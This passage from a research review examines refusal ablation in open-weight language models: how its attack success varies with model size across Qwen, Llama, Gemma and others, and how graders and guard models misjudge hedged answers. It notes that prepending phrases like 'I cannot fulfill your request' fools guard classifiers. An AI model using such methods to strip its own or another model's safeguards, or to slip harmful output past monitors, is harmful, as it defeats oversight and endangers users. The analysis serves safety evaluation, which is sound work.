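The project published the technical report and the blog post itself, without peer review. The formal version, Wedd's paper for the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, is still marked as a draft and covers the Qwen3.5 result in one paragraph. The only visible correction is the change of name to "hedging re-emergence", which concerns the interpretation. The two sets of figures, the refusals that contradict the blog post's claim that there were none, and the matching baseline counts remain unexplained.

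Failure-First calls for repeating the work on other model families, such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The closest to an independent check on Qwen3.5 comes from model cards hosted by FriendliAI, which report results for one series of ablated models. These models complied with 99.8 percent of the HarmBench requests at 2B and all of them at 4B and 9B, but only 88.8 percent at 27B, a size that Failure-First did not test. Any answer other than a refusal counts as a success in these scores. They agree with Failure-First's broad rate of 100 percent at 9B, but they don't measure whether the larger models added more warnings.

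## How attack success after ablation varies with model size

The strict rate falls with model size in the Qwen3.5 series, but this trend is less convincing because other model families do not consistently show it. After ablation, harmful requests succeed less often with larger Llama-2 models, about equally often across the tested sizes of the original Qwen, and more often with larger models in two other families. Changing the test conditions can also affect the success rate more than a tenfold change in size.

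### Qwen and Llama-2 up to 72 billion parameters

Arditi and colleagues had comparison figures from HarmBench for six of their 13 models, three from the original Qwen family and three from Llama-2. They gave each ablated model 159 HarmBench requests and used a classifier to judge whether each attack had succeeded. They ran the test with and without the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request.

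| Model | Success before ablation | After, with system prompt | After, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

(The rates before ablation move in steps of half a point, as they would with 200 requests, so they probably come from a slightly larger set.)

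With the default system prompts, size makes little difference in Qwen, while the larger Llama-2 models look much safer than the small one. Most of that apparent safety depends on the prompt. With Llama-2 70B, seven of the 159 requests succeeded with the system prompt and 100 succeeded without it, a difference of 58.5 percentage points. The difference between the 7B and 70B models under the default prompt is 18.2 points.

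Without the system prompt, attack success in Llama-2 still declines with model size, but only between 7B and 13B. From 13B to 70B, the number of successful requests rises from 97 to 100. The drop from 7B to 13B is too large to be explained by the sample of requests, but it is only one comparison between two models.

Llama-2's default system prompt includes instructions to be safe and to leave out harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues therefore tried Llama-2's prompt on two ablated Qwen models. Attack success fell only from 79.2 to 75.5 percent at 7B and from 84.3 to 78.0 percent at 14B, so the wording alone does not explain the gap between the families. They then tried 12 different system prompts on the 7B model from each family. Success averaged 30.0 percent for Llama-2 and 76.7 percent for Qwen, with standard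 deviations of 23.3 and 5.9 points.

Ablated Llama-2 models evidently still act on a system prompt that tells them to be safe, so some safety behaviour survives. Whether this effect grows with model size depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. The prompt lowered the attack success rate by a nearly constant amount: 57 percentage points at 7B, 54 at 13B and 59 at 70B. But the relative reduction grew with size, as the success rate with the prompt was 28 percent of the rate without it at 7B, 11 percent at 13B and 7 percent at 70B. The prompt offers little protection in practice, because anyone who holds the weights can delete it.

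### Twenty-four models up to a trillion parameters

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) made the widest comparison, in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They work for Cracken AI and wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. They made the same kind of partial edit to 24 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, using a direction derived from cybersecurity examples. They measured how far each model's refusal rate fell on 360 harmful prompts. They identified refusals using a list of stock phrases, so the study does not measure how much harmful content the answers contained.

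Refusal fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model, and not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters. The difference was even larger between two neighbouring models from one family, Qwen3-8B, where refusal fell by 38.9 points, and Qwen3-14B, where it fell by 1.4. The team concluded that susceptibility depends on the particular model, not its size, and sorted the models into three tiers. An asterisk marks a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

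| Family | Tier, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B partial; 8B high; 14B resistant; 30B* partial; 32B partial; 235B* resistant |
| Gemma 3 | 1B high; 12B partial; 27B high |
| Llama 3 and 4 | 1B, 3B and 8B high; 70B partial; 109B* resistant; 400B* partial |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B high; 14B high |
| DeepSeek | 16B* high; 671B* high |
| Mistral | 24B resistant; 123B resistant |

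Attack success after ablation does not rise or fall consistently with model size across these families. Llama comes closest to a steady decline as size increases, but its six models span several releases, and the two largest also have a different architecture from the rest.

When the families are pooled, attack success tends to be lower in larger models. Seven of the eight smallest models are in the high tier, compared with three of the middle eight and two of the largest eight. This could mean that refusal is harder to remove from larger models. But six of the largest eight are mixture-of-experts models, compared with one of the smallest eight, and Hadetskyi and colleagues report that refusal in such models is spread more widely across the layers. The same partial edit may therefore have removed less of the refusal from those models.

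Mixture-of-experts models also make size ambiguous. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, about as many as the ordinary Qwen3-32B. The two Llama 4 models have 109 and 400 billion parameters and fall into different tiers, yet both use 17 billion per token.

The team names the safety training method as the strongest predictor. Models trained with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, had a median fall of about 30 points. For models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the team reports a range of 5 to 8 points. That range cannot cover all of them, because every Qwen3 model is labelled GRPO, including Qwen3-8B, which fell by 38.9 points. Seven of the study's eight training labels each apply to only one developer's models, so the effect of the method is almost impossible to separate from everything else that developers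 do differently.

The paper is also inconsistent about some models. GLM-4.7 is "fully resistant" in the text but partly susceptible in the table of models. Gemma-3-27B is in the high tier, although its fall in the appendix is only about 13 points, so the tiers are best read as rough groupings.

Mistral-Large's score of zero reflects the edit more than the model. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools remove its refusal, although for every topic. Results also depend on the test prompts. Kimi K2's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 88 to 51 percent on the public benchmark prompts, but from 100 to 7 percent on prompts the team wrote. The team observed that its edited models complied most readily with requests similar to the examples used to derive the refusal direction.

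### Gemma 4 in seven languages

Model sizes are easier to compare within one family, using one kind of edit and one set of prompts. *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model*, a self-published blog post by gustipardo, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 alongside publicly available ablated versions, all made with the same script. The test used 100 harmful requests in English and their translations into Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese, German, Arabic and Hindi. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the answers into compliance, partial compliance and refusal. The success rates count only full compliance and are averaged over the seven languages.

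| Model | Effective size | Before ablation | After ablation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | about 2.3B | 4.1% | 42.9% | 38.8 points |
| E4B | about 4.5B | 10.7% | 68.1% | 57.4 points |
| 31B | about 31B | 13.1% | 64.4% | 51.3 points |

The strict rate rose by 25 points between the two smaller models and then changed little, whereas in Qwen3.5 it fell with each increase in model size. The results therefore do not support a general rule that larger ablated models comply less.

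gustipardo emphasises that compliance peaks at the middle size, but the evidence for a peak is weak. E4B complied more often than 31B in four languages and less often in the other three. The post puts the standard error of each average at about 1.8 points, which treats the 700 answers behind it as independent. They are answers to the same 100 requests in seven versions. If a model always gave the same verdict in every language, the standard error would be about 4.7 points, larger than the 3.7-point difference between the two models. The increase from E2B to E4B is too large to explain in this way. The original Qwen series has a similar bump at 14B, which disappears when the system prompt does.

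The post suggests an explanation based on language. Ablating a refusal direction derived from English prompts should affect other languages only to the extent that they share that direction. In the unablated models, the refusal directions for the seven languages were most alike in E4B, with an average cosine similarity of 0.37 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.31 in E2B and 0.27 in 31B.

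This cannot be the main reason for the difference between the models, because the difference also appears in English, the language of the edit. The rates varied less between languages than between models. In the ablated E2B, they lay between 39 and 47 percent across all seven languages, and in the ablated E4B between 64 and 74 percent.

The ablated models complied with Hindi requests less than average at every size. This is another reason to doubt a simple language effect, since one might expect safety training to be weakest in languages that are less common in the training text, such as Hindi.

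The post says that E2B "still refuses the majority of harmful prompts" after ablation. The published rate does not establish this, because the 57 percent of answers not counted as successful attacks include partial compliance as well as refusals. Some of those answers may also have been unsuccessful because E2B was not capable of the task.

### Refusing a task and being unable to do it

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Willing but Unable* to separate these two possibilities. They gave safe Python code to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, and asked for a version with an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker pass commands to a database. They wanted labelled examples for training software that detects such flaws. Success is easier to judge here than with most harmful requests, because the code either contains the flaw or doesn't.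 Three automatic detectors examined each answer, and two of the researchers checked everything any detector flagged.

The code samples came from two existing collections, 20 from PromSec and 50 from SafeCoder. The team ran every sample three times through each model, before and after ablation, for 1,260 answers in all.

| Collection and model | Refused before | Succeeded before | Refused after | Succeeded after |
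|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromSec, 3B | 0.0% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| PromSec, 7B | 73.3% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| PromSec, 14B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| SafeCoder, 3B | 6.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| SafeCoder, 7B | 4.7% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |
| SafeCoder, 14B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

On PromSec, the refusal rate before ablation rises with model size, from 0 percent at 3B to 73 percent at 7B and 100 percent at 14B. On SafeCoder, the 3B and 7B models rarely refuse and the 14B model always does. The request was the same in both cases, but PromSec's samples are longer web applications. Carleo and colleagues suspect that these samples look more like the harmful examples in safety training, though they did not test this.

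For the 7B model, the estimated effect of ablation depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Its attack success rate rose by 68 points on PromSec but fell by about 5 points on SafeCoder, because the model had almost never refused the SafeCoder prompts even before ablation.

After ablation the 3B model refused almost nothing, yet it succeeded only 25 percent of the time on PromSec and 48 percent on SafeCoder. It sometimes copied the safe code unchanged and added a comment acknowledging the request, and sometimes edited the wrong part of the program. It had failed about as often before ablation, so surviving safety behaviour cannot explain its low success rate. A less careful grader could easily mistake the copied code and comment for a cautious answer that withholds the harmful part.

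Attacks that use ordinary requests can also fail without a refusal. When Arditi and colleagues asked an ablated Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb, its answer resembled a recipe for a bath bomb, with tips on colour and fragrance. An ablated Llama-3 70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained why it is round. A success rate counts both answers as failed attacks because neither was harmful, although the first reflects a misunderstanding of the request and the second reflects knowledge of the facts.

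Larger models are usually more capable, which tends to raise their success rate after ablation. This could hide an increase in caution, because a larger model might withhold more but also complete more of the tasks it attempts, leaving its success rate unchanged. The flat rates for the original Qwen family are compatible with this, and greater ability may partly explain the rise from E2B to E4B in Gemma 4.

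The experiment cannot show whether larger models are harder to ablate. Carleo and colleagues made more extensive edits to the 7B and 14B models, and they accepted an edited model only if it refused at most 5 percent of a separate set of harmful prompts. The near-zero refusal rates afterwards are therefore largely a result of how the models were selected. The study is also small and covers only one type of flaw in one family of models. On PromSec, the ablated 3B model's success rate had a standard deviation of 15 points across the three runs.

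### Other differences between small and large models

Small and large models often behave differently even before ablation. In Gemma 4, the ablated 31B model complied 21.5 points more often than the ablated E2B, but 9 points of that gap already existed between the unablated models. The unablated Qwen2.5-Coder models differed far more in how often they refused.

Developers may also train different sizes differently. Carleo and colleagues suggest that small models receive less safety training, but acknowledge that one model family cannot establish this. Training can change attack success even when size stays fixed. Across four models, the training method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* held average attack success under ablation to 2.5 percent, compared with 5.5 to 22.4 percent for the alternatives. Labunets compared copies of a small OLMo model released from several stages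 of training, but calls the comparison descriptive because it does not identify which stage changed the model's sensitivity to ablation.

The choice of grader can also create a trend. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) applied two graders to 900 answers from ablated models. A list of stock phrases classified 72.2 percent of them as non-refusals, while a trained classifier put the figure at 95.7 percent. Most of the disagreements involved answers with disclaimers. If larger models add more disclaimers, attack success measured with a phrase list would fall with model size even if every model supplied the same harmful content. Hadetskyi and colleagues used a phrase list, so this could explain some of the tendency in their pooled results.

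An edit that removes nearly all refusal from one model may leave much of it in another, and the remaining refusal can look like safety behaviour that survived because of the model's size.

### How to test the effect of size

A sound test would use models from a single family and generation, with the same architecture and, as far as possible, the same safety training at every size. It would need at least five sizes, because a ranking of only four models cannot reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the models should have more than 70 billion parameters. The studies by Arditi's and Hadetskyi's teams include models that large, but Arditi's has only one from each family on HarmBench, and Hadetskyi's mixes architectures within the families that reach the largest sizes.

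Every model should answer the same requests before and after ablation. Researchers could then track what happened to each request that the original model refused. Restricting the comparison to requests that every original model refused would remove the differences in baseline refusal, but it might leave only the most obviously harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-Coder, it would leave none of the PromSec requests, because the 3B model refused none of them.

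The pairing could follow *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which examined why language models abandon correct answers when a user pushes back. The paper generated both sets of answers with the same software, switching only the ablation on or off, and compared only questions that the model had initially answered correctly in both conditions. It estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, since repeated answers to one question are not independent, and the same approach would suit the translated requests in the Gemma 4 test. It also ablated a direction that had failed its earlier checks. If that had changed the behaviour too, the cause could have been general disruption to the model.

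A study can match the edits across model sizes in two ways. Applying the same procedure at every size shows how well that procedure works on larger models, but its strength may vary from one model to the next. Adjusting each edit until all the models refuse at the same low rate makes the remaining answers easier to compare, but it rules out finding that larger models keep more of their ability to refuse. A complete study would do both and report the results separately.

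The grader should then put each answer into one of four categories: refusal, hedged answer, failed attempt or full compliance. Harmless tasks of similar difficulty would help to identify the failed attempts. If a small model cannot make a comparable harmless change to a program, its failure to insert a security flaw is not evidence about its safety. For hedged answers, the grader should also record how much of the requested content each one supplies.

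A test of attack success needs answers long enough to judge. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares ablation on newer models and their predecessors, and limits answers to 512 tokens. Of the answers that were not refusals, 65.8 percent reached that limit, so many were probably incomplete. Gemma 4 often began to help and declined only after 50 to 100 tokens, so a test with a shorter limit would have recorded those answers as compliance.

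## When a hedged answer counts as a refusal, and where the hedging comes from

Graders often give the same label to answers that do very different things for the person who asked. Suppose a man asks a model to write a fake doctor's note so he can take Friday off work. If the model doesn't simply write the note, it could respond in four ways.

| Outcome | What the model writes | Does he get a usable note? |
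|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology, and a suggestion that he ask for a day's leave | No |
| Partial answer | A general explanation of when employers ask for doctor's notes, but no note | No |
| Hedged answer | A warning that forgery could cost him his job, then a complete note | Yes |
| Failed attempt | "Sure, here's your note", then a letter in which he asks for Friday off himself | No |

The earlier definition of a hedged answer, one that supplies some or all of what the user asked for, could cover both the general explanation and the complete note. The two need separate names because only the complete note helps him deceive his employer. From here on, "partial answer" means one that withholds the dangerous part, and "hedged answer" means one that supplies it.

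Failure-First's "partial" verdict covered both hedged answers that gave the harmful part and hedged answers that withheld it. The 45.8 percent of its ablated 9B model's answers that were hedged may therefore include some that withheld the harmful part.

### Schemes for sorting answers

Failure-First's three verdicts resemble those in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for the opposite problem, to measure how often models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers wrote 250 such questions, along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast, and sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which meant any mixture of the other two. For example, when asked about good ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 said it could not promote harmful activities and then listed ways to pass the time.

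That mixture takes the user a few extra seconds to read when the question is harmless, but when the question is harmful it can supply everything a refusal would have withheld. The scheme also counts any direct attempt as full compliance, however inaccurate, so the useless letter about Friday would qualify. This rule suits a study of whether models are willing to answer, but not a study of harm.

Later studies simplified the scheme in different ways. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) kept the three categories and put every ambiguous answer into partial refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) had GPT-4o label each answer with one word, "refusal" or "comply", and counted a polite refusal that redirects the user as a refusal. With only two labels, a hedged answer has to be grouped with answers that are either much more or much less harmful.

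Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, replaced categories with a score for how much an answer helps someone who wants the forbidden information. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

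Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. With some invented ratings, the four responses to the request for a doctor's note would score as follows:

- refusal: 0, whatever the ratings
- partial answer, rated 2 and 3: (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375
- hedged answer, rated 5 and 5: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1
- failed attempt, rated 2 and 1: (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125

The hedged answer gets the full score because the formula has no term for warnings. The partial answer gets some credit because its general information is accurate and loosely relevant. A mid-range score can therefore mean a safe overview or half of a dangerous set of instructions.

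Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, separate these cases by counting an answer as harmful only if it contains content that is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. They apply these conditions to each part of an answer, because a person who wants the harmful part can ignore any warnings around it. Of the four responses, only the hedged answer meets all three conditions.

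### Word lists

When refusals are identified with a word list, an answer counts as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase from the list. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, its answer began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and their word list counted it as a refusal. The word "illegal" is on some of these lists, and Yang and colleagues found it in about 15 percent of harmful answers.

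Word lists also miss refusals that use phrases not on the list. Röttger and colleagues compared their own labels with those from a word list and from GPT-4. In the table, the percentage of full refusals comes before each plus sign and the percentage of partial refusals comes after it. The word list cannot distinguish full refusals from partial ones.

| Model and prompts | Human labels | Word list | GPT-4 |
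|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with system prompt, safe | 38.0 + 21.6 | 48.4 | 30.4 + 5.6 |
| Llama 2 without system prompt, safe | 14.0 + 15.6 | 26.8 | 12.4 + 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B, unsafe | 23.5 + 12.5 | 7.5 | 26.5 + 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B with safety prompt, unsafe | 87.5 + 9.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 + 1.0 |

For Mistral 7B without a safety prompt, human readers found some form of refusal in 36 percent of the answers to unsafe prompts, but the word list flagged only 7.5 percent. A word list can make a model look safer than it is by counting hedged answers as refusals, or less safe by missing refusals and counting useless answers as successes.

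Errors that exaggerate harm dominated in the data Souly and colleagues collected. They paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, a word list overstated the jailbreaks' success by 0.484 on average. Its ranking of the jailbreaks by effectiveness on GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to run opposite to the human ranking, with a correlation of −0.394.

Much of the hedging comes from failed attempts to answer. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model retrained to remove its safety training, which would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. Failure-First also used jailbreak prompts on models that had already lost much of their refusal, so some of its "partial" verdicts could be due to the prompts making the answers worse.

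### Guard models and refusal phrases

Guard models are classifiers that developers use to filter harmful requests and answers, and that researchers also use as graders. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that a short refusal phrase can cause guard models to misclassify text even when the harmful content stays the same.

To build training data for guard models, researchers often take harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful answers from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A guard trained on such data can learn to treat a refusal phrase as evidence that the whole answer is harmless.

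Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful answers and added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the beginning of each. As a control, they added sentences that contained no refusal, such as "The capital of France is Paris". They tried three sentences of each kind and recorded how often at least one of the three changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. The percentages below are shares of the 282 answers.

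| Guard | Caught originally | Changed by a refusal phrase | Changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard 7B missed more than half of the harmful answers it had originally caught. It was trained on WildGuardMix, and the GuardReasoner models were trained on GR-Train. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data derived from Aegis2, whose creators had added 5,200 synthetic safe answers with more variety, including explanations of harm and offers of other help. Refusal phrases affected these two guards little more than the control sentences did.

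The effect grew as the phrase became more complete. "I apologize" alone changed WildGuard's verdict on 7.1 percent of the answers, and "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" changed it on 37.7 percent. Refusal phrases at the end of the answers also changed the verdict, on 59.4 percent of a second test set. WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether the model refused, and the phrases at the beginning changed that verdict from compliance to refusal for 51.5 percent of the 282 answers.

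One of the control sentences was "This topic involves safety considerations", which is close to a mild warning. Since the controls barely affected WildGuard, the main danger seems to be answers that claim to refuse and then comply. A guard might correctly grade an answer with an ordinary disclaimer. But Feng and colleagues inserted the phrases artificially and did not test the warnings that ablated models write themselves.

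Smaller guards were usually easier to mislead. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate was 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher on average. Feng and colleagues partly repaired this weakness by switching off a small share of the components inside seven guards. This cut the average failure rate for phrases at the beginning from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, with little effect on ordinary grading.

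### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can follow more detailed instructions than a guard model, but it also has trouble recognising partial refusals. In Röttger and colleagues' comparison, people labelled 21.6 percent of Llama 2's answers to safe prompts as partial refusals when the model had its system prompt, while GPT-4 labelled only 5.6 percent of them that way. GPT-4 also refused to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful answers, so the researchers had to label them as compliance themselves.

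The grading instructions matter as much as the model that follows them. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o four published sets of grading instructions. With one set, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave an average of 4.0 to harmful answers that began with a refusal and then complied, 4.4 to irrelevant answers, and 4.7 to answers that merely repeated the request. Under Souly and colleagues' instructions, the judge must ignore disclaimers and treat irrelevant answers as refusals. With those instructions, GPT-4o scored the harmful answers above the useless ones.

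Another set of instructions says explicitly that an answer is safe if it agrees to help but supplies nothing, yet GPT-4o gave such answers an average score of 0.96 out of 1. It scored "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide to stealing your neighbors puppy", with no guide after it, above an answer that described methods of pet theft.

Even the most accurate judge in Souly and colleagues' study was less accurate in the middle of the scale, with an average error of 0.196 on answers that people considered at least partly harmful, compared with 0.077 over all answers. A study of hedging depends on those answers, so its grader needs a separate check against human labels for partial and hedged answers, because good agreement on outright refusals is weak evidence of good agreement on these.

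### When the partial answer is the goal

Developers increasingly want models to give partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives as well as refusing. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits, is part of this trend.

Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour accordingly. The old policy required models to refuse requests that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. The new one prohibits answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may therefore describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms, but not in usable detail. If a user openly states that they intend to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

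o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics, but GPT-5 declined to give the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A word-list classifier would count GPT-5's response as a refusal because it opens with an apology. A grader with three categories might label it partial compliance, the same label it would give a complete answer with a warning.

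OpenAI used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of cases and less helpful in 30 percent.

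The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. OpenAI was testing its own models, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but the matched pair showed a similar shift on the broader set of prompts.

OpenAI's graders scored safety and helpfulness separately, which avoids confusion over partial answers. A general overview counts as safe and somewhat helpful, while complete instructions count as unsafe even with a warning. Anyone who ablates a model trained this way should expect partial answers from the original model, and should therefore measure whether ablation adds the details those answers left out.

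### Farzulla's nine models

Farzulla set out to explain which harmful requests models answer with warnings. The study covers seven ablated models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and two unablated ones, Qwen3-30B and Devstral-Small. The models' 215 answers concern finance and fraud, chemistry, information security, and violence.

Two raters marked an answer as containing a disclaimer if it had any of six elements: a claim of educational purpose, a legal warning, advice to get permission, advice to consult a professional, an ethical caveat, or a refusal to give complete information. The raters agreed closely on the 50 answers Farzulla used to check them, but they could see which model had written each one. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, then classified every answer as safe or unsafe. Subtracting Farzulla's published counts gives the last column of the table.

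| Subject | Answers | With a disclaimer | Unsafe, with a disclaimer | Unsafe, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and fraud | 45 | 35 (77.8%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Chemistry | 49 | 33 (67.3%) | 31 of 33 (93.9%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| Information security | 65 | 33 (50.8%) | 23 of 33 (69.7%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) |
| Violence | 56 | 17 (30.4%) | 11 of 17 (64.7%) | 27 of 39 (69.2%) |
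| All | 215 | 118 (54.9%) | 98 of 118 (83.1%) | 70 of 97 (72.2%) |

Disclaimers did not keep answers safe. Llama Guard classed 98 of the 118 answers with disclaimers as unsafe, a higher share than among answers without them, and Farzulla suggests that disclaimers may even be associated with harmful content. The difference arises mostly because answers about finance and chemistry were usually unsafe and usually carried disclaimers. If the answers with disclaimers had been unsafe at the same rate as those without them in the same subject, 95 of the 118 would have been unsafe, close to the actual 98. Once the subject is known, the presence of a disclaimer is therefore almost no help in predicting whether an answer is harmful.

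The writing-habit view predicts this. However, a verdict of safe or unsafe cannot show whether an answer that includes a disclaimer omits some of the harmful detail.

The disclaimer category also includes outright refusals, because refusing to give complete information counts as one of the six elements. Some of the 20 answers with disclaimers that Llama Guard classed as safe may have been refusals. If all of them were, Llama Guard classed every answer that only added a warning as unsafe.

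Counting refusals as hedged answers makes it harder to compare ablated and unablated models too. Disclaimers appeared in 49 percent of the ablated models' answers and 70 percent of the unablated models' answers. If many of the unablated models' disclaimers were in refusals, genuine hedging could have been at least as common in the ablated models. The comparison also lacks a matched baseline, so the difference would not measure the effect of ablation even if refusals were excluded.

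### How reliable the pattern is

Farzulla calls the shortage of disclaimers in answers about violence the "Violence Gap". Disclaimers appeared in 63.5 percent of the other answers, about twice the rate for violence. Farzulla writes that models were 3.99 times more likely to include them there than in answers about violence, but 3.99 is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common.

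The nine models contributed between 11 and 40 answers each, and answers from one model tend to resemble one another. When Farzulla allowed for this, finance and chemistry still had clearly more disclaimers than violence, but the difference between information security and violence was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.084). Farzulla warns that nine models are barely enough for this kind of correction.

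Seven of the nine models added disclaimers less often to answers about violence than to other answers. One of the seven, Qwen3-8B, gave only one answer about violence, so its gap means very little. The gap was largest in the ablated Gemma 3 model, which added disclaimers to none of its five answers about violence and to 14 of its 15 other answers. An ablated Llama model showed the reverse, with disclaimers on four of five answers about violence and five of the other 15.

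The models also answered different selections of prompts, although according to the paper's appendix all nine received the same 40 core prompts. That would have produced at least 360 answers, but the study has only 215, and five of the models gave 20 each. Every answer had a limit of 512 tokens, which could have cut off warnings at the end of longer ones.

Llama Guard's errors also make the count of 98 unsafe answers with disclaimers uncertain. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the same version and size of Llama Guard caught 62.4 percent of harmful answers, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 37 of 1,406 harmless ones. If its error rates were similar on Farzulla's answers, it missed harmful answers far more often than it wrongly flagged harmless ones, and the true number could be higher than 98. But Yang and colleagues found that guards of this kind often class irrelevant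 or empty answers as harmful, so some of the 98 could be failed attempts.

### Genre and its rivals

The order of the four subjects fits Farzulla's explanation that models copy each genre's conventions about warnings, although Farzulla judged those conventions only informally. The paper also lists several rival explanations.

Developers may have included fewer violent requests in safety training, so the models learned to be less cautious about them. Farzulla replies that the gap also appears in the two unablated models. But those models were safety-trained too, so uneven safety training would produce the gap in them as well, and Farzulla's point does not count against this explanation.

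The models may instead be responding to the user's likely intent. Novelists, historians and forensic scientists all have ordinary reasons to ask about violence. Farzulla's prompts make this plausible, because two of the ten core prompts about violence ask for fiction. One requests "a scene where a character plans a murder", which many models would reasonably write without a warning. Farzulla could easily test this explanation by separating the existing answers to requests for fiction from the answers to direct questions. If the direct questions about violence still received few disclaimers, the intent explanation would be much less plausible.

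Legal risk could also produce the pattern, since hacking and financial fraud involve specific laws that people often cite. Its effect is hard to separate from that of genre, because laws are one reason financial and security writing contains so many warnings.

The remaining alternative explanation is that ablation left some refusal directions in place, perhaps those specific to violence. But the study counts refusals as disclaimers, so leftover refusals about violence would raise the disclaimer rate for that subject, which is the lowest. The surviving directions would have to concern finance or chemistry to produce the gap. This explanation would also have to account for the gap in models that nobody ablated. The rate for violence is about 30 points below the rate for the other subjects in the ablated models and 40 points below it in the unablated ones. (Farzulla's smaller figures, 22 and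 30, come from subtracting the rate for violence from a total that already includes violence.) Leftover directions may explain the results for some models, such as the Llama model with the reversed pattern, but they cannot fully explain the gap.

The genre explanation therefore holds up best against the several-directions view, and less well against explanations based on gaps in training or the user's likely intent. Rewriting the same request in several genres would help test it, but a request for a story might seem to have a more innocent purpose than a request for a tutorial, so every version would need to state the same purpose.

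Farzulla did not run a further check with harmless prompts. If warnings were as common in a model's answers to ordinary questions about savings accounts as in its answers about fraud, they would look like a habit of financial writing. If they appeared only in the answers about fraud, the content of the request would matter more than the genre.

### Warnings before safety training

The most direct way to tell a writing habit from an effect of safety training is to examine a model before its safety training. If Farzulla is right, a base model should already add warnings to financial writing and leave them out of crime fiction.

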